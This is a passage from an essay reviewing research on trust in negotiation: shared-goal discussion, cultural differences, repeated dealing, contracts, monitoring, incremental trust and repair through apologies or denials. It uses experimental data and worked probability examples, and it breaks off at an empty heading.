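Small talk is meant for two individuals, but companies often send teams, which know more but tend to trust each other less. Balliet and Van Lange found that trust is also less strongly linked to cooperation between groups than between individuals. In four face-to-face studies, Swaab, Lount and colleagues (2021), in *Setting the stage for negotiations*, tested a more businesslike opening, in which the two teams held a structured discussion of their shared goals before bargaining. The discussion increased trust, the use of good bargaining strategy and the teams' joint gain, though the researchers also identified conditions in which it does not help.

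An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes one of the studies, in which 284 MBA students negotiated the rights to a television show. Price was the only one of the four issues on which one side's gain had to be the other's loss. Some groups talked about shared goals for five minutes before bargaining, and their joint gains were 9% higher, or $391,446 on average, than those of groups that started bargaining at once.

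This is a large gain from a five-minute discussion, and the comparison with groups who went straight to business is good evidence that the discussion caused it. It is less clear that the discussion worked by building trust. One of the issues was an agreement to make future seasons, which would have benefited both sides. Teams that discuss what they both want may well notice such an issue whether or not they come to trust each other. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a negotiation in which discussing shared goals gives no clue to the best deal.

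A negotiator can try discussing shared goals without settling this question first. The discussion takes little effort and reveals less than a list of priorities would. In the sale of the machine, the two sides could agree that they both want it running and paid for, without the buyer admitting to an idle line or the seller to being short of cash.

### Culture

Both meta-analyses drew mostly on samples from Western countries or on comparisons of those countries with a few others, so the figures may not apply everywhere. Gunia and colleagues have compared Indian and American negotiators in several studies, including work published in 2011. They distinguish between bargaining by asking about the other side's interests and priorities and answering in return, and bargaining by making offers and arguing for them. Asking and answering questions requires trust, because asking reveals what a negotiator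 doesn't know and answering reveals what they value.

Indian negotiators trusted less than American ones. They asked and answered fewer questions, made and defended more offers, understood the other side's priorities less well, and created less value. To check whether the style of bargaining matters, the researchers prompted a group of Indian MBA students to rely on arguing for offers. These students understood each other less well and created less value than a comparable group.

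It is harder to show that nationality affects value through trust. Nobody can assign people to a country at random, and Indians and Americans differ in many ways besides trust. Lu and colleagues offer one reason for the difference. India and China have strict social norms and punish people who break them, so their citizens can cooperate without trusting each other personally. Americans have looser norms and rely more on trust. If that is right, Indian negotiators may do worse in a classroom exercise with strangers, where no family, employer or community is watching, than they would in a real deal.

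Gunia and colleagues warn against assuming that a country's average describes any one person. The gap they describe applies to negotiating a new business relationship, and someone wary of a new supplier may trust his relatives completely.

Gunia and colleagues' main example shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of trust outside the laboratory. In October 2008 the Indian carmaker Tata gave up on building its $2,500 car, the Nano, in the Indian state of West Bengal after two years of trying. It moved the project to the state of Gujarat, where it invested about $427 million. Gunia and colleagues blame a lack of trust for the failure. But the government of West Bengal had seized 997 acres of farmland for the factory before the talks began, and farmers and an opposition party were resisting the project. The negotiators had good reasons to doubt that the state could keep its promises, however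 well they got on. The two states also share a national culture, so national culture can't explain why one deal failed and the other succeeded.

Gunia and colleagues advise negotiators to judge trust by what people do at the table instead of by where they come from. Suppose a buyer asks a seller what matters most to him. If he asks her the same, they can keep exchanging information. If he replies with another argument for his price, she can answer one small question first and see whether he does the same. If he still only argues, she should stop volunteering information and switch to a method that needs less trust, such as multi-issue offers.

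## Whether repeated dealing and binding contracts build trust

Suppose a customer has paid a supplier for each of thirty monthly orders. She may have learned that he is honest, or only that he wants her to fill the next order. The difference hardly matters while the orders continue, but it matters a great deal once he announces his retirement or a bank guarantee that has been protecting her runs out. Several researchers have recreated this situation in the laboratory by letting people deal with each other under some incentive to behave well, then removing the incentive to see whether any trust remains.

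### Strangers who meet once

The usual baseline for judging what an incentive adds is the trust game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, which has a $10 stake and tripled transfers. They ran it with 32 pairs of students who were anonymous to each other and to the experimenters. Nobody could build a reputation, sign a contract or punish cheating.

According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 trustors sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 trustees whose trustors had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than the trustor had sent. On average, trustors lost about 50 cents. The six who sent $5 got back an average of $7.17, and the five who sent everything got back an average of $10.20. The other 19 senders sent $85 in total and got back about $55.

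Berg and colleagues then showed 28 new pairs a summary of what the first 32 had done. The new trustors could see that sending money had not been profitable on average, yet they sent slightly more, $5.36. Trustees also returned more, so the average trustor gained $1.10. The increase in the amount sent was not statistically significant, and the increase in the amount returned was significant only at the 10% level. *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, which repeats the experiment and extends it over several sessions, reports weaker and more mixed patterns. Learning how other strangers behaved therefore seems to do little for trust between strangers, at least when nobody can tell who is honest.

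### Eight loans to one borrower

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used an eight-round lending game to test Kreps and Wilson's reputation model, in which selfish people imitate honest ones until the game is nearly over. In each round a lender chose whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan chose whether to repay it. Defaulting usually paid the borrower more, but the researchers included a small chance that the borrower's payoffs would favor repaying, so lenders could not be sure which kind of borrower they faced.

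After the players had gone through the eight rounds many times, they behaved roughly as the model predicts. Selfish borrowers kept their word early and broke it late, though they held out longer and repaid more often than predicted. This would make sense if lenders believed that, besides the borrowers with special payoffs, another 17% would repay anyway. Camerer and Weigelt call this a "homemade" belief because the players brought it with them. With the supplier's threshold of 0.6, even a 17% chance of honesty would keep her shipping willingly until only three shipments remained.

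Researchers can make almost any model fit if they infer players' beliefs from the behaviour they want to explain. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, therefore ran the game again. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs they got much the same results. Then they changed what borrowers earned. In the model, if the supplier's goods become worth $20,000 to the customer instead of $16,000, an exploitative customer near the end should still pay as often as before. He pays just often enough to keep the supplier indifferent between filling the next order and refusing it, and her costs haven't changed. The supplier should fill the last order half the time instead of five times in eight, so that the customer still does equally well by paying $10,000 for the previous order or stealing it.

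Ochs and Neral's players responded systematically to the new payoffs, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Ochs and Neral's estimate of the homemade belief also differed from Camerer and Weigelt's. The evidence therefore supports the broad pattern of early good conduct and late default better than it supports the precise calculation the theory uses to explain that pattern.

### Fixed partners and passing strangers

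In *Repetition and Reputation* (2004), Bohnet and Huck examined how much trust remains when people no longer have an incentive to build a reputation. A trustor could stay out, which gave her 50 cents and the trustee 10. If she trusted him, he could honour her trust, giving her 80 cents and himself 40, or exploit it, giving her 30 and himself 90. She stood to gain 30 cents or lose 20, so trusting paid on average only if more than 40% of trustees honoured her trust.

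The 312 participants played twenty rounds. For the first ten, some had the same partner throughout, some were paired with a new stranger each round, and some were paired with new strangers but could see how each had behaved before. For the last ten, everyone was paired with strangers whose past behavior they could not see.

| Partner in the first ten rounds | Trustors who trusted, rounds 1–10 | Trustors who trusted, rounds 11–20 | Trustees who honoured trust, rounds 1–10 | Trustees who honoured trust, rounds 11–20 |
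|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new stranger each round | 32% | 23% | 30% | 18% |
| A new stranger with a visible record | 43% | 19% | 55% | 18% |
| The same person | 59% | 32% | 61% | 28% |

Fixed partners and visible records both made trustees much more honest, although the effect weakened towards the tenth round, as the reputation model predicts. After that round the incentive ended, and most of the honesty disappeared. Anyone who concluded from the first ten rounds that people were generally reliable would have lost money in the next ten, because fewer than 40% of trustees honoured trust.

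Good treatment in the first ten rounds raised later trust only among trustors who had dealt with strangers all along, where honesty cost a trustee money and earned him nothing. Trustors who had seen honesty under an incentive disregarded it and judged the new situation by what happened in it. They were right to, because a trustee's early honesty predicted his later honesty only if he had been playing with strangers.

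Bohnet and Huck suggest that a long partnership can make people more trustworthy even after it ends, but the evidence is thin. Trustees who had kept one partner for ten rounds afterwards honoured strangers' trust 28% of the time, against 18% for the others. The gap between them and the people who had met strangers throughout was not significant in a direct comparison, and was significant only at the 10% level in a more detailed analysis. Being trusted did not make trustees more honest either, whether this happened early or late.

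### What grows between the same two people

Trust passed from one anonymous stranger to the next may be a poor model for two people who go on working together. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Ferrin, Bligh and Kohles (2008) used two simulations of a joint venture to study how trust and cooperation affect each other, between individuals and between groups. They found the most consistent support for a spiral in which one party's cooperation improves the other's opinion of it, leading the other to cooperate and so improve the first party's opinion in turn. Support was less consistent for the ideas that one party's good opinion directly encourages the other's, or that cooperation directly encourages cooperation. The partners' opening moves strongly influenced the direction of the spiral. These results do not contradict Bohnet and Huck, since a person may repay trust to the one who gave it without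 treating the next stranger any better.

Whether such trust lasts after the negotiation is harder to study, because most experiments end when the participants sign. One exception involved 260 undergraduates at a French business school. A week before negotiating, they answered three questions about how far they would trust other people in a negotiation. They then spent 25 minutes in pairs negotiating a job offer with eight issues, and all 130 pairs reached agreement. They rated their trust in their counterpart immediately afterwards and again a week later.

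Students' trust in their counterpart was 0.39 points higher after the negotiation than before on a seven-point scale, and it had barely changed a week later. Students who were pleased with their own result trusted their counterpart more right after the negotiation. The change over the following week was linked instead to satisfaction with the relationship. Trust rose a further 0.35 points among students one standard deviation above average on this measure, and did not change reliably among those one standard deviation below. A general readiness to trust people predicted the immediate rise but not the later change.

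The initial rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because before the negotiation the students rated people in general, and afterwards they rated a particular classmate with whom they had just reached a deal. Answers to the three questions were also only loosely consistent with one another, scoring between 0.61 and 0.68 out of 1. The students were free to see each other during the week, so the later rise may have come from further contact between those who liked their counterparts and not from the negotiation. Still, the study suggests that a counterpart who got a good price but felt badly treated may trust the negotiator at the signing and be no more trusting when the first delivery is due.

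### When the contract disappears

A contract gives both sides a reason to behave well even if they have no relationship. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied what people learn about each other while a contract is in force. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes the experiment, published in 2002. One player had $8, which she could keep, leaving the other player with nothing, or hand over to him, which tripled it to $24. He could split the $24 evenly or keep $20 and leave her $4. Compared with keeping the $8, she could gain $4 or lose $4, so handing it over made sense if she thought he was more likely than not to share.

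In a four-round game, researchers told some participants that the other player had chosen to use a binding contract, and everyone in that group trusted him. After two rounds, the researchers told them that he had now rejected the contract, and the share who trusted him fell to about 40%. Among participants who never had contracts, about 86% trusted the other player at the start, and that share did not drop in the third round.

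Malhotra and Murnighan explain this through attribution, the way people infer the causes of behavior. When someone repays a debt without a contract, the most likely explanation is that he is trustworthy, but when a contract requires him to pay, the contract explains the payment and his character remains unknown. Kuwabara adds that this applies to strong and conspicuous enforcement, such as formal contracts or fines. Bayes's rule led to the same conclusion about the customer with a bank guarantee.

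But attribution of this kind should leave the players where they started. If two rounds under contract had taught them nothing, they should have entered the third round like strangers, about 86% of whom trusted in this game. Instead, only 40% of the players trusted. The most obvious explanation is that the other player had turned the contract down. An honest person gives up little by signing a promise to do what he already intends to do, so a refusal looks like a wish to be free to cheat. Suppose a player thinks that 80% of people are honest, and that every cheat would refuse the contract but only one honest person in four would. A refusal then cuts her estimate from 80% to 50%, which is exactly her threshold for trusting.

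The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to withdraw the contract at random, so that its absence revealed nothing about the other player. Bohnet and Huck's results suggest that losing an incentive does less damage on its own. When the fixed partnerships ended, trust among those players fell by almost half but stayed at or above the level among players who had never had fixed partners. A supplier should therefore interpret a customer's refusal to renew a guarantee differently from a bank's decision to stop selling guarantees. In either case, she has learned less about the customer than his payment record suggests.

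Malhotra and Murnighan recommend non-binding agreements, such as informal promises. These set out what each side expects but leave people free to break them, so keeping them still shows good faith. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) reports that non-binding agreements raised both trust and trustworthiness in a trust game where players could communicate before any money moved. A supplier can use an informal agreement for the parts of a deal where she could bear a disappointment, and a binding contract for the rest.

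### Watching and being watched

Monitoring raises the same difficulty. In Strickland's 1958 experiment, each supervisor oversaw two workers who performed equally well, but had to check one far more often than the other. Supervisors came to trust the closely watched worker less, and when they could later choose whom to check, they kept watching him. Though this seems unfair to him, they had more evidence that they could trust the other worker, who had passed up many chances to slack, while he had had little chance to prove himself. They would be wrong, however, to conclude from this that he was lazy.

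Being watched can also change how people behave. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in an experiment published in 2006. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who received double. Beforehand, the principal could require the agent to give at least 10 points or leave him free to choose. A selfish agent would give 10 when forced and nothing when free. On average, agents gave about 23 points when free and about 17.5 when the principal set the minimum. Some agents did exploit their freedom, but the others gave so much less when the minimum was set that the average fell, and many of them said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Fewer than a third of the principals set it.

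When the minimum was 20 points, the difference almost disappeared, because a strict enough rule offsets the goodwill it loses. Other researchers repeated the experiment four times and found in 2012 that the resentment varied a good deal in size and was seldom large enough for control to backfire. Falk and Kosfeld's result is therefore better read as a warning about weak controls than as a general case against control.

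Strickland's supervisors lost trust in the person they watched, while Falk and Kosfeld's agents reacted to a principal who seemed not to trust them. Ferrin, Bligh and Kohles (2007), in *Can I Trust You to Trust Me*, argue that researchers should keep each party's own trust, monitoring and cooperation distinct from the other party's. In practice, a buyer who inspects every delivery loses the chance to learn whether her supplier would be careful without inspection, and may also make him less careful. She can avoid much of the first problem by leaving some things unchecked at the time and reviewing them later, for instance in an annual stocktake. She can reduce the second by inspecting every supplier in the same way, so that she doesn't single him out.

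### Firms that use both

Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger studied companies that bought information services and found that managers who wrote more customised contracts also relied more on trust and cooperation with the supplier. Using both was associated with better results, according to WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. This suggests that binding contracts do not generally prevent trust, but it does not prove that they produce it, since managers may do both for the partners they value most. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, notes that firms often govern the same exchange by both contract and relationship, which is why scholars argue about how each affects the other.

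Separating contract clauses by purpose reduces the contradiction with the laboratory results. Some clauses control the other side through penalties and inspection rights. Others coordinate the work by setting out who does what, when, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Researchers who reviewed more than 150,000 pages of records on 102 business disputes found that controlling clauses raised the firms' trust in each other's competence but lowered their trust in each other's goodwill, and on balance made them less likely to continue working together. Coordinating clauses raised trust in competence without lowering trust in goodwill, and made the firms more likely to continue. Clear duties also prevent misunderstandings like those that Nadler's law students mistook for bad faith in their e-mails.

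A contract can also support trust by making possible a deal that would not otherwise happen. The supplier needs a 60% chance of payment before she will risk $6,000 for a gain of $4,000. If a contract would let her recover half of her loss in court, her threshold falls to 3,000/7,000, or 43%. She would still refuse a customer who she thinks has a 20% chance of paying. If she came to think his chance was 50%, she would ship with the contract but not without it. A laboratory experiment with buyers and sellers of labour, in which the researchers varied trust and enforcement separately, found this pattern. Better enforcement produced large gains only where trust was already high, and higher trust produced gains only where enforcement was adequate.

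Once they start dealing, the supplier can learn about the customer from how he acts where the contract leaves him a choice. Suppose she undercharges him by $500 and he points it out, though no clause obliges him to. If every honest customer would do this but only three in ten exploitative ones would, her estimate of the probability that he is honest rises from 0.4 to 0.69. A contract that tried to settle every detail would have deprived her of that evidence. Such contracts are also brittle. Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of the drug companies Johnson & Johnson and Amgen, whose disagreement over the meaning of a contract ended in a bitter lawsuit.

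Moderate contract enforcement may be worse than either weak or strong enforcement. In an experiment published in 2001, Bohnet, Huck and Bruno Frey found that people kept their agreements less often when the chance of enforcement was moderate than when it was low or high. A moderate chance of winning in court is enough to persuade a trustor to go ahead without checking whom she is dealing with, but not enough to deter a cheat. When enforcement is weak, she deals only with people she has reason to trust, which benefits honest people. A supplier with a moderate chance of winning in court should therefore consider how the customer would behave if the supplier lost.

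### Whether to take small steps

Most of this suggests starting with small risks, such as a modest order on open credit. In *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust*, Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) argue that small steps can fail because the person taking a cautious risk thinks of it as a friendly opening, while the other person notices how much the first held back.

*Attributions of trust and the calculus of reciprocity* (Pillutla, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2003) reports a trust game in which only senders who sent all or nearly all their money came out ahead. Sending nothing was the next best choice, better than sending a small or moderate amount. The researchers set the amounts sent, from $2 up to the whole sum, and told recipients whether the sender had started with $10 or $20, so recipients knew how much the sender could have risked. The more recipients received, the larger the share they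 returned, and those who received everything felt obliged to repay it.

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's figures don't clearly fit this pattern. Their trustors gained $2.17 on average by sending half, and only 20 cents by sending everything. But very few people chose either amount, and those who saw the earlier results gained the most by sending everything, $3.17 compared with $2.14 for sending half. Pillutla and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on how the size of a gesture affects the response, because they controlled the size.

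Weber and colleagues also explain why people take large risks on near-strangers. Dependence is unpleasant, so someone who badly needs a relationship and has few alternatives is inclined to see the other party as trustworthy. This sometimes starts a valuable partnership that someone more detached would have refused. But the buyer with the idle production line has good reason to distrust her first impression of the seller, because her need makes her want to believe him.

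The main point of a small step of trust is that larger ones can follow, which a one-off game rules out. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested small steps in a game with a three in four chance of another round after each one, so games lasted four rounds on average. In some games a trustor could choose no, low, medium or high trust, and in others only no trust or high trust. One trustee in eight was a computer that always honoured trust.

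Their calculation for the basic version shows when a trustor can afford to skip the small steps. By never trusting, she earns 24 points a round, or 96 over an average game. If she trusts fully and the trustee is honest, she earns 56 a round, or 224. If he cheats, she gets nothing in that round and 24 in each round after it, which averages 72. With a share *m* of honest trustees, full trust pays when

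224*m* + 72(1 − *m*) > 96,

or when *m* is above about 16%. The computer already supplied 12.5%, so it was enough for about 4% of the students in the trustee's role to be honest too. Other versions raised this figure by making betrayal more costly, by making honoured trust less profitable, or by doing the latter and adding three computers that always cheated.

| Version | Students who must be honest for full trust to pay | Joint gain achieved with small steps available | Joint gain achieved with all or nothing |
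|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4% | 33% | 46% |
| Betrayal costs more | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Honoured trust pays less | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Honoured trust pays less, and three computers always cheat | 42% | 13% | 1% |

The last two columns give the share of the possible gain from full cooperation that the pairs achieved, and they differ significantly only in the first and last rows. The option of small steps held people back when most could safely trust fully, but it kept trade going when cheats were common. The trustors never earned significantly less for having the option, so the losses from unnecessary caution fell mainly on the people they were testing.

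Small steps also need time to work. Kartal and colleagues point out that in games with a known end, stakes cannot grow for long because fewer rounds remain after each one. They also note that in an earlier experiment with employers and workers, the successful relationships had high wages and hard work from the start. A supplier with three shipments to make should probably decide at once whether she trusts the customer, while one who hopes for years of orders can begin with a $1,000 limit.

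A limit could still offend a new customer, but unlike the players in these experiments, a supplier can explain her decision. If she gives every new customer the same limit and tells them when it will rise, they have much less reason to take it as a personal judgment.

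## Whether explanations and apologies restore trust

A month after signing, the buyer of the machine learns from one of the seller's mechanics that the factory has had almost no work all spring, so the seller's story about overtime was a lie. Researchers call this a trust violation, an act that falls short of what the trustor expected. The term also covers broken promises and bad work. Such acts are common. In a 1994 study by Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau, 55% of respondents said their employer had failed to give them something they believed it owed them.

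*How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, a review of research on trust repair, defines repair as any rise in trust above its level just after the violation, and complete repair as a return to its level before. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, give three reasons why repairing trust can be harder than building it. A violation can push trust below the level at which strangers start, so it may have to rise further. The offender has to overcome a bad expectation as well as create a good one. And the victim may go on remembering the violation however well the offender behaves.

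### What each side has to do

Lewicki and Bunker set out steps for repairing trust in 1996, and versions of them now circulate as business advice. In the version on the blog Anecdote, the offender recognises that a violation has occurred, works out what caused it and admits having caused it, admits that it did harm, and accepts responsibility for the effects. Even recognising the violation can be difficult, because often only the victim knows that anything is wrong, as when a seller doesn't know that the buyer has talked to a mechanic.

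Repair also depends on the victim. Tomlinson, Dineen and Lewicki (2004), in *The Road to Reconciliation*, describe her as judging who was responsible and how much the violation harmed her, while feeling some mixture of anger, hurt and frustration. She may decide that the relationship can't recover or was never worth much. She can also forgive the seller, giving up her resentment and her wish to punish him, and still never buy from him again. Trust can start to recover only if she is willing to let him try to rebuild it.

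Dirks, Lewicki and Zaheer (2009), in *Repairing Relationships Within and Between Organizations*, distinguish three ways repair can work. The offender can change how the victim explains the act, for instance by persuading her that it was a mistake and not an attempt to cheat. He can restore the balance between them, perhaps with an apology or a payment, since a lie harms the victim's standing as well as her finances. Or he can change the structure around them by accepting inspections or penalties that would make a second offence unprofitable. Someone who thinks trust is only a judgement about incentives should expect structural changes to account for nearly all of the repair. Apologies and denials are a good test of that view because they leave the incentives unchanged.

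### Why one lie outweighs one mistake

The victim's conclusion depends on whether she blames the offender's ability or his honesty. Kim and colleagues call these competence violations and integrity violations, and they explain the difference using work that Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer published in 1979. Most people believe that a skilled person sometimes does badly, through bad luck or lack of effort, but that an unskilled person can't do a hard job well. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it. They judge honesty the other way round, because they believe that dishonest people often behave well but honest people seldom behave badly. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a player who is seen as a home-run hitter after one home run and an employee who is seen as an embezzler after one theft.

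Bayes's rule gives the same result without any bias on the victim's part. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that her maintenance mechanic is skilled, and he botches a repair. If skilled mechanics botch one job in ten and unskilled ones four in ten, her estimate falls to 0.5. Then he manages a difficult repair that half of skilled mechanics could do but only one in twenty unskilled mechanics could. Her estimate rises to 0.91, higher than the original 0.8.

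Suppose she also puts the chance that he is honest at 0.8, and he bills her for a service he never carried out. Honest mechanics do this one time in fifty, because they muddle their records, and dishonest ones do it one time in four. Her estimate falls to 0.24. A correct bill the next month raises it only to 0.29, and he would need ten correct bills in a row, including that one, to get back to 0.8.

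### The accountant's tax return

Earlier experiments had given conflicting results about whether an accused person should apologise. In 1989 Ken-ichi Ohbuchi and colleagues found that victims thought better of someone who apologised for harming them, and were less aggressive towards him. But in a 1988 study by Janet Sigal and colleagues, people who watched a staged political debate gave more votes to a candidate who denied sexual or financial misconduct than to one who apologised for it. Kim and colleagues suspected that both results were right, and that the best response depended on the kind of violation.

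In one experiment, 200 students imagined they were hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a recorded interview played by actors. The recruiter tells the candidate that, according to people at her last firm, she filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In half the recordings, they say she didn't know the tax rules, and in the other half, that she did it on purpose. The candidate then either takes responsibility, apologises and says it won't happen again, or denies the accusation, blames office politics and says the firm has nothing to worry about. The recordings are otherwise identical. A separate group of 71 students rated her just before the accusation and again just after it, before she had replied.

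| Rating out of 7 | Before the accusation | After it, before a reply | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, if she didn't know the rules | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Honesty, if she did it on purpose | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Likelihood of hiring, if she didn't know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Likelihood of hiring, if she did it on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

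An unproven accusation alone did a job candidate great damage, and either a denial or an apology repaired some of it. When she was accused of deliberate fraud, a denial recovered about 86% of the drop in her chances of being hired, and an apology recovered about 55%. These percentages are rough because different students rated her before and after her reply.

The case for apologising after a mistake is weaker than the usual summary of this experiment implies. With about 50 students in each group, the gap between 4.56 and 4.22 on hiring could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues had also reasoned that an apology would help because people readily believe that someone who lacks a skill will acquire it. But students rated her skill almost the same after an apology (4.56) as after a denial (4.46). The apology did improve her reputation for honesty, apparently because she had admitted she didn't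 know the tax code.

Later work supports the advice to apologise for mistakes. In *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025) registered their predictions in advance and repeated the design with 204 employees in Switzerland instead of students. Their candidate had mistakenly sent a whole department a confidential e-mail meant for her supervisor. Employees rated their trust in her at 5.34 out of 7 if she apologised, and at 4.58 if she denied the fault and blamed unclear instructions. A randomly chosen employee who heard the apology would trust her more than one who heard the denial about 68% of the time.

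All the employees then learned that the candidate had kept her local volleyball club going through years of hard work. Maliqi and colleagues expected this to help her more if she had already made a good impression by apologising. It helped her about equally in both groups, so the apology still led to higher ratings, although by only 0.29 points on the longer questionnaire that followed. This suggests that a bad first answer doesn't stop people from taking in good news later. The study did not test whether denial works better after a deliberate offence.

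### When the accused is guilty

Advice to apologise for mistakes and deny dishonesty is harmless for innocent people, but it tells those who did cheat to lie again. Denial might also work badly for them if the truth came out, and Kim and colleagues tested this with 444 more students. After the interview, these students read a memo reporting that a state accountancy board had investigated the accusation and found the candidate either guilty or innocent.

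| Accusation and ruling | Honesty after apology | Honesty after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Didn't know the rules, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Did it on purpose, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Did it on purpose, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

After a mistake, a false denial hurt the candidate badly once the board had ruled. After deliberate fraud, students rated a candidate who had confessed no more honest than one who had lied about it and been found out (2.63 against 2.72). Kim and colleagues conclude that people punish a false denial of fraud too little to discourage it. But in their own data, students were much less willing to hire the candidate who had lied, which is a large exception to that conclusion.

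Together, the two experiments suggest that a cheat who wants to be hired does better by confessing only if the chance of exposure is above roughly 41%. Denial earns a hiring rating of 4.45 if nobody finds out and 2.82 if somebody does, which averages 4.45 − 1.63*r*, where *r* is the chance of exposure. Confession earns 3.57 without a ruling and 4.07 with one, which averages 3.57 + 0.50*r*. The two averages are equal when *r* is 0.88/2.13, or about 41%. A cheat who cares only about seeming honest does at least as well by denying, even when exposure is certain.

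These figures come from separate groups of students, and they are harder to interpret because the ruling used the word "malfeasance" even when the accusation was ignorance. But Fuoli and colleagues, who studied companies, found that denial outperformed apology despite strong evidence of guilt. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that apologising for an ethical failure both raised and lowered trust. People believed an apology more than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame, which raised their trust, but an apology also led them to blame the organisation, which lowered their trust.

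*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which silence from the accused was a poor response to both kinds of violation. Like an apology, silence leaves the suspicion of guilt in place, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the person means to do better.

A listener can judge how much weight to give a denial by considering how many guilty people would also deny the charge. If all of them would, a denial is no evidence of innocence. If she thinks there is an even chance of guilt, and half of guilty people confess while innocent people always deny, a denial lowers her estimate to 33%. Denials are therefore believable only as long as some guilty people confess, and listeners who treat confession harshly make it rarer.

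Kim and colleagues recommend trusting people more for admitting what they did, or less for lying about it. A negotiator can do this by announcing terms in advance. A buyer might tell a seller that she will keep dealing with him, with inspections, if he corrects anything untrue now, but will stop if she finds out later. Unlike the students in the experiment, she would be giving a dishonest seller a reason to confess.

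The buyer should also be careful about how the seller describes what he did. The accountant misfiled the same return in every version of the film, and only the reason given for it changed. An offender who says "I got the dates wrong" can make an integrity violation look like a competence violation, then apologise for it with little loss of trust. If the seller claims he misread his order book, the buyer could ask to see it before accepting this, since an honest mistake would normally leave traces there.

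### What makes an apology work

Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, divided apologies into six parts: expressing regret, explaining what went wrong, acknowledging responsibility, promising not to do it again, offering to repair the damage, and asking for forgiveness. Participants rated the parts singly and in combination, both as bare definitions and in a story about a violation. They rated apologies with more parts as more effective. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, followed by the offer of repair, and asking for forgiveness mattered least. That order makes sense if victims want information, because a request for forgiveness shows only what the offender would like. Participants also rated apologies for incompetence as more effective than apologies for dishonesty, which agrees with the accountant experiments.

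Tomlinson and colleagues compared the effect of an apology with that of other things the victim knows. They asked 45 graduate business students to imagine running a printing firm. Pat, a juice bottler who has bought labels from the firm for three years, informally agrees to take 500,000 labels but orders only 100,000, costing the firm $40,000 in revenue. For about half the students, the loss was $5,000 instead. Each student then read 48 versions of what happened next, covering every combination of five features, and rated how willing they were to repair the relationship. Because the features varied independently, the square of each one's weight gives its share of the variation in the ratings.

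| What differed between versions | Weight | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Pat seemed sincere | 0.34 | 12% |
| Whether it was likely to happen again | 0.26 | 7% |
| Whether past dealings had been good | 0.23 | 5% |
| Whether Pat apologised at all | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Whether Pat acted quickly | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| Whether Pat took the blame or cited outside causes | 0.03 | 0.1% |

In a study of students' reactions to a broken promise, sincerity mattered far more than speed or wording, and an apology counted for more when it seemed sincere. The past and likely future of the relationship together explained 12% of the variation in reactions, about as much as everything the person who broke the promise did afterwards (13%). After a large loss, students gave slightly more weight to the past relationship and slightly less to the chance of another broken promise. Differences between the students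 themselves explained 38%, more than all these factors combined, so the same apology may get very different reactions from two people.

The large weight students gave to sincerity is of limited practical use, because the story told them that Pat's apology appeared sincere. A real victim has to judge whether an apology is sincere, and an offender who plans to do it again has good reason to seem sorry. NOBL's *How to Rebuild Trust in the Workplace*, a consultancy's guide adapted from Lewicki and Bunker, warns that a half-hearted apology can make a person seem less trustworthy. It advises people to apologise when they feel remorse, which is sound but gives the victim no way to check whether the remorse is real.

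The victim may find it easier to judge whether the violation will happen again. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that an extensive apology works by persuading the victim that whatever caused the violation is unlikely to recur, and tests this in two experiments. On this account, the explanation in the apology matters a good deal. If Pat says that a supermarket cancelled a contract, the printer can ask whether other supermarkets might do the same.

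A good history may also protect an offender for less time than he expects. In experiments that Rachel Campagna and colleagues published in 2022, favourable early information about a person softened the effect of a violation at first, but two weeks later the violation still did damage and the early information no longer softened it. This gives Pat a reason to act while the printer still has the good years in mind, even though speed itself made little difference to the students' ratings.

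Tomlinson and colleagues warn that repeated apologies may lose their effect because the offender stops seeming sincere. A 2026 study by Trofimchuk and Littman, listed in FORRT's atlas of replications, tested a similar claim about politics, that apologies lose value as they become common, and found no evidence of it among 1,075 Australians. That claim concerns how common apologies are in public life, which is different from one customer apologising every month for paying late. The supplier in that case has good reason to discount the apologies, since each late payment is new evidence that the cause has not gone away.

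### When the listener has lost something

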